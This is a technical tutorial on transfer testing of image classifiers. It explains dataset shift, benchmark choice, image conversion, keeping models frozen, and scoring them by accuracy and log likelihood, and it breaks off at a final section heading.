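# Transfer Testing of Image Classifiers: Measuring Robustness to Dataset Shift with Log Likelihood and Output Entropy

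## What transfer testing is

Transfer testing measures how well an image classifier handles images from a source it was not trained on. The tester trains a classifier on images from one source, called the original domain, then freezes it and scores it on images from another source, called the new domain. The new images might be digits in another group's handwriting or X-rays from another hospital. The test measures how far the score falls and how confident the classifier is when it is wrong, since an error at a stated probability of 40% usually does less harm than the same error at 99%.

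Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) named the procedure transfer testing in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*. They trained classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and tested them on three other digit collections without further training.

### From raw scores to probabilities

An image classifier takes in the pixels of an image and assigns it to one of K classes, which the developer fixes in advance. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers (the weights) take their values during training. The last layer puts out K raw scores, one per class. These are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little alone. The softmax function turns the logits z_1 to z_K into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

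p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and horses gives a picture the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier predicts "cat", and its confidence, the probability of the top-ranked class, is 0.665.

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all three would not change them. The ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the gap between their logits, so a gap of 5 gives odds of about 148 to 1 and a gap of 10 gives about 22,000 to 1. In an ordinary network, the logits are a linear function of the features from the earlier layers, so the gaps keep growing as those features move further in a given direction, no matter how unusual the image is. Bradshaw and colleagues give this as a reason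 to distrust the softmax on unfamiliar data, because it assigns high probabilities far from the boundary between classes, in regions with no training examples.

The probabilities also always sum to 1 over the K classes. An ordinary softmax has no "none of these" class, so the closest it can get is a uniform distribution.

### Why a good test score does not travel

Developers test a classifier on held-out images that were not used in training, because a large network can fit its training images very closely, including their quirks. The classifier's score on this test set estimates how well it will do on new images of the same kind, and the estimate can be precise. With 10,000 test images and a true accuracy of 99%, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points.

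That precision depends on the assumption that the later images come from the same distribution as the test images. A held-out set usually shares a great deal with the training set, including the cameras, the way of cropping, and often the people who chose the pictures. If most of the cows in a collection stand on grass, a classifier can use the grass to recognise cows and score well on the held-out set, but this may not work on images from another source.

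Accuracy can drop drastically on a new dataset. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization*, recount an early experiment by Torralba and Efros in which a classifier for detecting people reached 99.6% accuracy on the collection it was trained on and 11.8% on another. That experiment predates the spread of deep networks in image recognition, so a drop that large may not be typical today, but deep networks have the problem too. Snoek and Nado (2020), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, cite deep networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays whose accuracy varied widely at hospitals outside the training data, partly because hospitals took and processed images slightly differently. High accuracy at the first hospital did not indicate at which others the networks would perform poorly.

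### Dataset shift and its kinds

Dataset shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the test data. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, write it as an inequality between two joint distributions,

P(X, Y | E = e_s) ≠ P(X, Y | E = e_t),

where X is the image, Y its label, and E the domain, with e_s for the source of the training data and e_t for the target. A joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y), and Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, use these factors to sort the shifts by which part changes and which part stays put.

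In covariate shift, the images look different, so p(x) changes, but the correct label for any given image, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian". A blurred camera or thicker fog than the designers planned for has the same effect.

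In label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change but the distribution of images within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia predictor trained in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of which show the disease, and then used during an outbreak in January. If the true rate has risen to 5%, the odds of pneumonia for every X-ray go up by a factor of about 53, by Bayes' rule. An image whose correct probability was 10% in August should now get about 85%, but a frozen classifier still gives it 10%.

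Semantic shift means that the images belong to none of the classifier's classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. Accuracy and log likelihood (a score for the probability given to the correct class) are meaningless here because no class is correct. Output entropy can still measure whether the probabilities spread out across the classes.

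Papers use these names differently. Yang and colleagues treat "semantic" and "label" shift as one category. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, formally define semantic shift as a change in p(y|x) with p(x) constant, which Xiao and Snoek call concept shift. A reader comparing papers should therefore rely on the definitions rather than the names.

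Real data sources also tend to mix kinds of shift. A second hospital may well have both a different scanner and a larger share of seriously ill patients, and the fall in a classifier's score there will reflect both. Standard transfer testing measures this combined effect on images whose correct labels are among the K classes, but does not by itself separate the causes.

### No further training

Transfer testing measures a classifier's score on a new domain without adjusting the classifier to that domain. The word "transfer" can cause confusion with two older practices that make such adjustments to raise the score. In transfer learning, a developer takes a network trained on one task and continues training it on data from another. Domain adaptation keeps the task the same and adjusts the classifier using images from the new domain, often without labels. Bradshaw and colleagues make this distinction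 when they state that they do not fine-tune their models.

Transfer testing is most closely related to domain generalization, which aims to train a classifier on one or more domains so that it works on domains outside its training data. Researchers in that field commonly use transfer testing to check whether training has achieved this goal, by leaving one domain out of training and testing on it without adaptation.

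Freezing a classifier takes some care, because it can adapt without anyone intending to train it. The survey by Xiao and Snoek covers methods that adjust a network while it makes predictions, some of which change only its normalization, the steps that rescale values inside the network. A tester can change the normalization by accident. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which in test mode use averages stored during training. If the tester leaves these layers in training mode, they compute new averages from the test images, which changes the network being tested. Choosing among saved versions of a classifier by their scores on the new domain similarly leaks information from that domain into the choice of classifier. Zhou and colleagues warn that selection on test-domain data can give misleading results, including overly optimistic ones.

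### Right, or at least unsure

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) sets two goals for a model facing a new distribution. The model should often perform well, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a person for help. An image classifier meets the second goal if it spreads its probability over several classes when its top-ranked class is likely to be wrong. A good result in a transfer test is therefore a classifier that stays accurate or, failing that, becomes uncertain.

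Confident errors are dangerous because they get past the safeguards around the classifier. Suppose a clinic sends every scan with a confidence below 0.9 to a radiologist. A wrong diagnosis at 0.6 takes the radiologist a few minutes to review, but no one reviews the same diagnosis at 0.99. Amodei and colleagues describe this case and extend the worry to safety checks that themselves rely on a trained model, such as a vision system that confirms a route is clear. Such a check can fail silently because the model that should raise the alarm is itself wrong. Bradshaw and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a self-driving car trained on one style of road sign encounters another.

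A classifier's uncertainty is useful only if it is higher on images the classifier is more likely to get wrong. A classifier that gave equal probability to every class on every image would never be confidently wrong, but it would be useless. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often its predictions come true, by giving every image the overall class frequencies. A transfer test therefore reports accuracy alongside any measure of uncertainty.

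In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that as they distorted test images more strongly, classifiers became less accurate without a matching rise in uncertainty, which is a dangerous way to fail. In their digit experiment, most methods still gave high-confidence predictions on images from entirely unrelated collections. Results have since improved, though not for every model. In the experiments of *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident as the shift grew, while current-generation models moved only slightly in that direction. Researchers are still studying which remedies work under dataset shift, and *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports a comparison that involved training 420 models. Given these differences, it is sensible to test the particular classifier one plans to deploy.

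### The steps of a test

In order, a transfer test runs as follows.

1. Train the classifier on the original domain, or take one that someone has already trained, and settle every design choice using images from that domain alone.
2. Freeze it. The weights, the stored normalization averages and the choice of saved version all stay fixed from here on.
3. Score it on the original domain's held-out test set. This is the starting score, and without it a low score on the new domain is hard to interpret.
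4. Choose one or more new domains whose images carry labels from the same K classes.
5. Convert the new images to the size and colour format that the classifier expects, in the same way for every classifier in the comparison.
6. Run the frozen classifier on the new images and save all K probabilities for each one. The top-ranked class alone is enough for accuracy but not for log likelihood or output entropy.
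7. Compute accuracy, log likelihood and output entropy on both domains, and take the differences.
8. Repeat the whole procedure for the rival classifiers, and for several separately trained copies of each, since two training runs of the same design can differ by chance.

Many such comparisons include the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. A deep ensemble is a group of networks (five by default) that train separately from different random starting weights. The user averages their predicted probabilities. Snoek and Nado found that it was the most robust to dataset shift of the methods in the 2019 benchmark, and that about five networks were enough. An ensemble of five takes five times as much compute to train and run as a single network, so a tester who includes one should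 say so next to the scores.

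## Choosing the new domains and preparing the images

A classifier can keep nearly all its accuracy on one new domain and lose most of it on another, so the results of a transfer test depend largely on which domains are chosen. Most public test sets are paired with one of a few original domains. The most common are ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training photographs from the web in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gathers 29 sets for testing models under dataset shift, 27 of them image sets. The table gives the sizes it lists for some of the best known.

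| Test set | Original domain | Classes | Test images | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | ImageNet | 1,000 | 3 versions of 10,000 | a fresh collection |
| CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2 versions of about 2,000 | a fresh collection |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet | 1,000 | 50,889 | style |
| ImageNet-R | ImageNet | 200 | 30,000 | style |
| PACS | three of its four styles | 7 | 9,991 over all four | style |
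| DomainNet | some of its six image types | 345 | about 587,000 over all six | style |
| Camelyon17 | other hospitals | 2 | 85,054 | hospital |
| iWildCam | other camera sites | 182 | 42,791 | camera site |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet | 1,000 | 50,000 per corruption and severity | added damage |

### What each type of domain can show

The mildest new domain is a set of new images collected in much the same way as the originals. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs for the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet, gathered by a similar procedure, and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses it to measure robustness to natural changes in sampling and collection. A lower score on ImageNetV2 means that the original score depended partly on details of the original collection, but the tester can't tell which details, because nobody changed any of them on purpose. CIFAR-10.1 is the equivalent for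 CIFAR-10, but it has only 2,000 images. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, so a one-point gap between two classifiers may be due to chance.

Changes of style are much larger. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Researchers usually train on three of the styles and test on the fourth, which gives four transfer tests. DomainNet extends the idea to 345 classes. A sketch has an outline but little of the texture of a photograph, so these sets test whether a classifier can work without texture. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, sorted the images of several such sets into natural images and renditions, such as sketches and paintings. In ImageNet-R and four of DomainNet's six parts, at least 5% of the images did not belong to the group that the name implies.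 A photograph in a test on drawings will usually raise the score.

Changes of place or equipment come closest to the shifts a classifier undergoes in real use. WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice, includes Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital outside the training data, and iWildCam, where the task is to identify animals photographed by automatic cameras at new sites. However, changes of place or equipment mix several kinds of shift. In the chest X-ray data that *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* uses, the scanners, the patients and the proportion of patients who are ill all change at once.

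Synthetic corruptions make the cause of a fall in performance clear, but findings on them do not always hold for real shifts, which is why the calibration study just mentioned uses natural ones. ImageNet-C takes the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and adds noise, blur, weather effects or digital artefacts such as heavy compression, at five severities. The photographs and their classes stay the same, so the damage causes the entire fall. The usual version has 15 corruptions, but Yu and colleagues count 19 because they include four extra ones, so a tester should say which version a score refers to.

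In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tried to combine control with realism by using an image generator to produce pictures of 100 ImageNet classes under 14 changes, such as heavy snow, fog or a painted style, at adjustable strength. But generating the pictures introduces its own shift. ResNet-50, a standard network, recognised 74% of the generated pictures before any of these changes were applied, and 68% when the team had not first fitted the generator to ImageNet. Such a test therefore needs the score on generated pictures at zero strength as a second baseline. In a check of 300 images, people found three that did not show the intended class at all.

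Unrelated images, such as close-ups of textures for an animal classifier, test semantic shift, so only output entropy and confidence apply to them. Some methods for adjusting a classifier's probabilities use a small set of such images. The calibration study used a public set of textures for this, and anyone who does the same needs a different set of unrelated images for the test.

### Why one domain is not enough

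Classifiers are hard to compare on a very easy domain, where they all score near their ceiling, or on a very hard one, where they all score near chance. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test set designed to avoid this problem. It contains photographs distorted in six ways that seldom occur on the web, such as rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures. Each distortion has five intensities, from nearly harmless to so severe that classification is hopeless. The accuracies of nine models with the same web pretraining had a standard deviation of about 27 points on this set, compared with an average of about 10 on other common sets. The set has more than 130,000 images, a number chosen so that a three-point gap between two models would be statistically significant.

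The ranking of classifiers can also change as the shift grows. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that, for the painted style, an ordinary vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) did better than its rivals at low strength and worse at high strength. For the cartoon style, the ranking stayed the same at all strengths. They treat two classifiers as tied when their one-standard-error intervals overlap, which is a lenient rule, so some of the smaller changes in ranking may be noise. Still, testing at a single strength or averaging over strengths would have hidden the reversal for the painted style.

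Errors built up gradually under snow, but under the cartoon style the networks began to misclassify most images at about the same strength, 1.5 on a scale that runs to 2.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the networks may begin to answer "comic book", which is an ImageNet class.

For an ImageNet classifier, a sensible selection might be ImageNetV2, every severity of ImageNet-C, one set of drawings and one unrelated collection. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), a paper on detecting a classifier's mistakes, uses ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. It holds back ObjectNet, an independent collection of photographs taken under controlled conditions, as a further test. Comparisons on ImageNet-A need some care because its makers kept only photographs that one particular network got wrong, so that network's score on it is necessarily low.

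### Matching the classes

Two datasets with the same classes may still use different label codes. SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from Google Street View photographs, stores the digit 0 under the label 10 in its original files. A tester who overlooks this counts every zero, 6.7% of the test set, as an error.

Often the new domain covers only some of the classes, as ImageNet-R does with 200 of ImageNet's 1,000. The tester can mask the others by dropping the 800 unused logits and applying the softmax to the remaining 200. If those 200 classes had total probability S before masking, masking divides each of their probabilities by S, and the image's log likelihood rises by -ln S. For example, if S is 0.6 and the correct class had probability 0.3, its new probability is 0.5, and the log likelihood rises from -1.204 to -0.693 although the classifier has not improved.

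Masking the outputs from 1,000 classes to 200 can never lower the log likelihood or make a right answer wrong. It also raises the log likelihood of a uniform prediction from -6.908 to -5.298 and lowers the highest possible entropy from 6.908 to 5.298. The starting score must therefore come from original-domain images of the same 200 classes, with the same mask. Otherwise, the drop in log likelihood would come from comparing a 1,000-way problem with a 200-way one.

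The alternative is to keep all the outputs, as Dünkel and colleagues did with their 100 classes. This test is harder and usually more realistic, because in real use there is no list of classes that won't appear. It also shows errors such as "comic book" that a mask could hide. When Dünkel and colleagues repeated part of the work on all 1,000 classes with a ResNet-50, they found that the subset had overstated the initial accuracy, but the average drops agreed. A subset may therefore be good enough for measuring a drop in accuracy but misleading about the accuracy itself.

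A third option is to merge fine classes into coarse ones. Li and colleagues grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16, such as "dog", "boat" and "tool", and gave each group the average of its members' probabilities. Summing the probabilities seems more natural because the fine classes are mutually exclusive, and the two rules can give different answers. For example, if an image has probability 0.15 for each of four dog breeds and 0.20 for each of two cat breeds, the sums are 0.60 for dog and 0.40 for cat. The averages are 0.15 and 0.20, or 0.43 and 0.57 after rescaling to total 1, so averaging predicts "cat".

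Bayes' rule justifies the average. If every breed was equally common in training, a group with twice as many breeds was twice as common, and dividing by the number of breeds removes that advantage. This suits LAION-C, which has 273 source images in every group. The sum would be better for a test set where dogs are more common. The averages must be rescaled to total 1 before they are used to compute a log likelihood.

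### Class frequencies and the blind guess

The SVHN test set contains 26,032 digits, including 5,099 1s but only 1,595 9s, because house numbers start with low digits more often than with high ones. A classifier that always predicted "1" would be right 19.6% of the time, almost double the 10% expected from random guessing.

The log likelihood of a blind guess changes as well. Someone who knew the class frequencies p_1 to p_K and nothing about the images would do best to state those frequencies every time, and the resulting log likelihood is

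p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + … + p_K ln p_K.

For ten equally common digits this gives the uniform level, -2.303. For the SVHN test set it gives -2.223, which is only slightly higher, but the difference can be very large when one class dominates. If 0.1% of X-rays show pneumonia, as in the August example above, the blind guess has a log likelihood of -0.008, against a uniform level of -0.693, and an accuracy of 99.9%. It makes sense to calculate the blind guess's log likelihood and accuracy for each new domain before looking at any classifier's results.

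Class frequencies also affect the accuracy of a classifier that uses the images, because some classes are harder than others. In *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) subsampled PACS so that the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. The accuracy of the same frozen classifiers fell from 83.1% to 76.9%, although the image styles had not changed.

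One remedy for class imbalance is to collect the same number of images for each class. Another is to report balanced accuracy, the mean of the per-class accuracies, but this becomes unreliable when some classes have very few images. Of iWildCam's 182 species, Zhang and colleagues count only 102 that appear in the test set, and 87 with five or more images.

### Converting the images

MNIST images are 28 by 28 pixels in greyscale, with a light digit on a dark background. Bradshaw and colleagues had to convert three other digit collections to that form. ANOMNIST has 900 digits, 90 of each, which one of the team drew with a little padding, as in MNIST. Semeion has 1,593 digits from 80 writers at 16 by 16 pixels, which the team enlarged to 28 by 28. The SVHN images are in colour and slightly too large, so the team shrank them and converted them to greyscale.

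Semeion shows how a conversion can create a shift. Each MNIST digit is scaled to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred in the frame, so it always has a dark margin. Semeion digits sometimes reach the border, and after enlargement such a digit can be 28 pixels tall, 1.4 times the maximum height in the training data. Bradshaw and colleagues were surprised at how hard the set was and thought the missing padding might be the reason. A tester could instead enlarge the digits to 20 by 20 and add a margin of four pixels on each side. Enlarging them to fill the frame tests a change of handwriting and framing together, while adding the margin tests mostly a change of handwriting. Either test is fair if the tester reports which version was used.

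Converting an image to grey can erase the digit. A common formula adds 0.299 of the red value, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue, so a pure red digit (red 255) disappears against a green wall (green 130) because both become 76. House numbers may also be dark on light, or pale and washed out. Inverting these images and stretching their contrast would make them look more like MNIST, but would also remove part of the shift that the test is meant to measure. A workable rule is to include a step if the finished system would apply it to every image without using the label.

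Normalisation, the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network, should use constants from the original domain, because other constants can exaggerate or hide the effect of the shift. If the training code maps black to -1 and white to 1, but the code for the new domain maps them to 0 and 1, black arrives as the value that meant mid-grey in training, and the measured fall in performance is partly due to a programming error. If the tester instead computes a new average brightness and spread from the new domain, night photographs come out about as bright as daytime ones, and the test no longer measures the shift in brightness.

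The simplest control is to put the original domain's test images through the same conversion. For Semeion, that means shrinking MNIST digits to 16 by 16, enlarging them again and scoring the classifier on them. Any drop from its score on the unconverted digits is due to the conversion alone. Looking at a few dozen converted images reveals most other conversion problems.

Some differences in format between the training and test images are already present in the source data. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a set of real photographs with labelled changes such as weather. Its accuracy was about 68% on the real bad-weather photographs, but stayed near 95% on images with weather they had generated, up to moderate strengths. They suspect that the real test pictures also differ from the training pictures in size, quality and noise, so the lower accuracy would not measure the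 effect of weather alone. The fog group also has only 24 photographs, so the standard error of its accuracy is near 10 points.

### Keeping the classifier frozen

The calibration study is a good model for making every choice without using the new domain. Its team kept the saved version of each network with the highest balanced accuracy on the original domain's validation set. They also fixed the strength of each training method in advance for all eight datasets, reasoning that nobody has the shifted test set beforehand.

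Developers who try one method after another on a well-known test set such as ImageNet-C gradually select methods that suit it, even if they never train on it. Li and colleagues cite earlier work finding that some ways of altering training images raised ImageNet-C scores only because the alterations resembled its corruptions. Holding back one test set until the end, as *A Canary in the Neural Mine* does with ObjectNet, reduces the problem.

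Batch normalization is the likeliest route for an accident. Such a layer takes each feature Z inside the network and computes

((Z - μ) / σ) γ + β,

where γ and β are weights from training, and μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, which a layer left in training mode takes from the test batch instead of from storage. Zhang and colleagues measured what that replacement does when the network has no other training on the new domain, with batches of up to 128 images.

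| Test | Stored statistics | Statistics from test batches |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 70.3 | 89.9 |
| iWildCam, macro-F1 | 31.0 | 30.5 |
| VisDA (3D models to photographs), average precision | 64.7 | 60.7 |
| PACS in random order, accuracy | 83.1 | 84.3 |
| PACS sorted by class, accuracy | 83.1 | 37.6 |

(Macro-F1 averages a score over the classes, so that rare species count as much as common ones.)

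On Camelyon17 the replacement recovers almost 20 points, probably because much of the difference between hospitals is in the overall colour and contrast of the tissue images, which a new mean and standard deviation can cancel. A tester who left the layers in training mode by mistake would report 89.9% and conclude that moving to another hospital does little harm.

The last row has the opposite error. When every image in a batch shows a dog, the batch mean contains much of what distinguishes dogs from other classes, and the layer subtracts it. Many datasets store images in one folder per class, so it is easy to leave a test set sorted by mistake. To check whether the batch affects the predictions, you can score the same images twice, changing the order and batch size the second time. A frozen classifier gives the same probabilities both times, apart from rounding.

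Recomputing the statistics is legitimate when the finished system will do it too. The result then belongs in the write-up as the adapted classifier's score, next to the frozen classifier's score.

### When the pretraining data already cover the new domain

Many current classifiers start from a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images. The original domain is hard to define because the web contains cartoons, sketches and blurred photographs as well as sharp ones. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that the pretraining data for such models likely already covers most existing domains, and that this contributes to their good scores.

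For corruptions, Li and colleagues support this with evidence from LAION, an open collection of captioned web images on which many vision models train. They easily found LAION images with the same kinds of damage as ImageNet-C. They also computed the FID, which measures the distance between two sets of images using features a network extracts from them. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. It was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and their own LAION-C. Their remaining argument, that recent models have levelled off on ImageNet-C but vary widely on LAION-C, is weaker because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar.

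They also trained a large pretrained model further on ImageNet photographs with the LAION-C distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images covered with patches of other pictures, while on undistorted images it fell from 99.8% to 99.2%. The distorted images evidently still contained enough information to classify most of them.

Copies of test images are the most obvious form of exposure. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that searching Google Images with pictures from ImageNetV2 turned up very similar or identical ones. But training images in the same style as the test images may matter more than copies. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had earlier found that CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on images with captions, still did well on new domains after they removed near-copies of the test images from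 its training data. At least 6.4% of that cleaned data still consisted of renditions. In LAION as a whole, after duplicates were removed, the share was at least 7.9%, or 16 million images, compared with 0.4% in ImageNet's training set. When they then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images alone, its performance on renditions dropped noticeably.

Exposure to similar images in pretraining does not fully explain how well models handle new domains. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) argue that what matters is how well the model learned those images, not just whether it saw them. When they split standard test sets on this basis, recent methods excelled on the part that pretraining had covered well, but every method they tried struggled on the rest. Li and colleagues had 19 people classify the LAION-C images under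 laboratory conditions, and the best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions. Those distortions are rare on the web, so some of the recent gain in robustness is probably real.

It is difficult to tell whether a model was trained on a particular test set. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, deliberately trained vision-language models on test data and found that existing detection methods either missed the contamination or gave inconsistent results. Their own method alters the test items in controlled ways and looks for models that fail on the altered versions. Searching for near-duplicate images can also produce false alarms. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 19.8% of the images in one medical test set had an extremely close neighbour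 in a public collection of medical figures. The share was 4.2% when a different network measured closeness. A manual check of every flagged image found that the matches showed the same kind of scan from the same angle, but of different patients.

If the pretraining data is unavailable, the safest new domain is one that cannot have been in it, such as photographs taken after the model's release or images that were never online. Artificial distortions are the next best choice, although LAION-C, a benchmark built from them, has been public since 2025 and may be included in later web collections. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it. If the classifier will only be used on sketches, its score on sketches is useful even if the pretraining data included sketches. Prior exposure matters when the score is used to predict how the classifier will handle images unlike anything on the web.

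## Measuring accuracy and held-out log likelihood

After the frozen classifier has run on both test sets, the tester has K probabilities and one correct label for every image. The simplest summary of them is accuracy:

accuracy = (number of images whose top-ranked class is correct) / N,

where N is the number of test images. Ties need a rule. A classifier that gives every class the same probability has no top-ranked class, and most software then picks the first class on the list. On SVHN, where 6.7% of the test digits are zeros, such a classifier would have an accuracy of 6.7% if 0 came first. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, split the credit among the tied classes instead, which gives 10%.

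Accuracy is the same whether the classifier gives its top class a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, so it can miss large differences between models. Ovadia and colleagues rotated and shifted MNIST digits by increasing amounts. Accuracy fell for every method and differed little between them, but their Brier scores, which use the probabilities of all K classes, differed clearly. One method, which treats the network's weights as uncertain, had the worst accuracy on the undistorted digits but the best Brier score under strong distortion.

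### Log likelihood and its drop

Log likelihood uses the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. If p_i(y_i) is that probability for image i, then

LL = (1/N) [ln p_1(y_1) + ln p_2(y_2) + … + ln p_N(y_N)].

The natural logarithm gives the log likelihood in nats (base 2 would give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits). An image scores -0.010 if the model gave its correct class a probability of 0.99, -0.693 if it gave 0.5 and -6.908 if it gave 0.001. Every tenfold fall in that probability lowers the score by 2.303 nats. Raising e to the power of the mean log likelihood gives the geometric mean of the correct-class probabilities, which is easier to picture. A mean of -0.05 corresponds to 0.951, and -1.25 to 0.287.

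The log likelihood drop is the difference between the two domains:

drop = LL(original domain's test set) - LL(new domain).

The drop between the two values above is 1.20 nats, so the typical probability of the correct class has shrunk by a factor of e^1.20, or about 3.3.

Papers differ in their sign conventions. Many report negative log likelihood (NLL), the usual training loss for classifiers. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes that most of the recent literature treats lower scores as better. Some papers report the sum over images instead of the mean.

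Log likelihood is safer to calculate from the logits than from saved probabilities. In single precision, a probability rounds to zero once its logit is about 104 below the largest, and if this happens to the correct class of one image, the mean log likelihood becomes minus infinity. Saving the logits alongside the probabilities avoids this, because the log probability can then be calculated directly as ln p_k = z_k - ln(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)). Standard software has a function for this that avoids rounding problems.

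One limitation of the drop is that it compares scores on two different sets of images. Gneiting and Raftery point out that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same cases, because some cases are harder to predict than others. Their example is the weather, which is more predictable in some places and seasons. Likewise, some images in a new domain may be too blurred for anyone to classify, and these add to the drop for every classifier. Comparing two classifiers on the same images keeps this difficulty equal for both.

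Second, a classifier can have a small drop because it already performs poorly on the source domain. For example, a classifier that gives equal probability to all classes on every image has a drop of zero. A tester should therefore report the log likelihood on both domains as well as the drop.

### Why honest probabilities score best

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecaster's stated probabilities once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the true probabilities are q can never expect a better score by stating some other p, and strictly proper if any other p has a worse expected score. Log likelihood is strictly proper, while accuracy is proper but not strictly so.

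Suppose that, among many equally smudged digits, 70% are 4s and 30% are 9s. The table gives the expected results for four possible predictions. The last column is the average probability given to the correct class, which is not a proper scoring rule, though it looks reasonable.

| Stated probabilities (4, 9) | Expected log likelihood | Expected accuracy | Average probability of correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
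| 0.5, 0.5 | -0.693 | 50% (tie) | 0.50 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | -0.611 | 70% | 0.58 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | -0.765 | 70% | 0.66 |
| 1.0, 0.0 | minus infinity | 70% | 0.70 |

Average log likelihood is highest when the classifier predicts the true probabilities. Accuracy is the same for any prediction that ranks class 4 first, and the average probability assigned to the correct class keeps rising as the prediction becomes more overconfident in class 4.

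In general, if the true probabilities are q_k and the stated ones are p_k, the expected log likelihood is the sum of q_k ln p_k. Subtracting the expected score for stating the true probabilities, which is the sum of q_k ln q_k, leaves the sum of q_k ln(p_k / q_k). Since ln x is never more than x - 1, this sum is at most the sum of (p_k - q_k), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Equality holds only when p and q are identical. The amount by which the expected score falls below its maximum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

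Gneiting and Raftery show that an improper rule can reward overconfident forecasts. They took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each made from five runs of a weather model. The five runs were too similar, since the typical error was 1.55 times the typical spread. They multiplied the spread by a factor r and found the r that scored best under each rule. Under four proper rules, the best r was between 1.62 and 2.41, which correctly widened the forecasts. Under the improper rule that corresponds to the last column of the table, the best r was 0.05, which would have made the forecasts almost certain and even more overconfident.

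### The uniform level

A classifier that gives probability 1/K to every class has a mean log likelihood of -ln K on any set of images, which is -0.693 for two classes, -2.303 for ten, -4.605 for a hundred and -6.908 for a thousand.

A classifier can have a lower log likelihood than one that ignores the images and gives every class the same probability, even when its accuracy is well above chance. The smaller of the two ordinary networks that Bradshaw and colleagues trained on MNIST classified 24.9% of the Semeion digits correctly, about two and a half times the rate of random guessing, but its log likelihood was -9.609. They interpret scores below -2.3, the uniform level for ten classes, as a sign that a classifier is making overconfident, incorrect predictions.

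A classifier's log likelihood can also fall below that of a uniform prediction on photographs. Ovadia and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on 80 corrupted versions of its test set, made by applying 16 types of damage at five strengths. The network's log likelihood was -2.356 or lower on a quarter of these versions. For an ensemble of ten such networks, it was -1.543 or lower on a quarter of them.

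A log likelihood above that of a uniform prediction is weak evidence that the probabilities are good, especially with many classes. When some classes are much more common than others, predicting the class frequencies for every image is a harder baseline to beat. But neither baseline depends on accuracy, which can greatly affect the log likelihood the classifier can achieve.

### Two models in opposite orders

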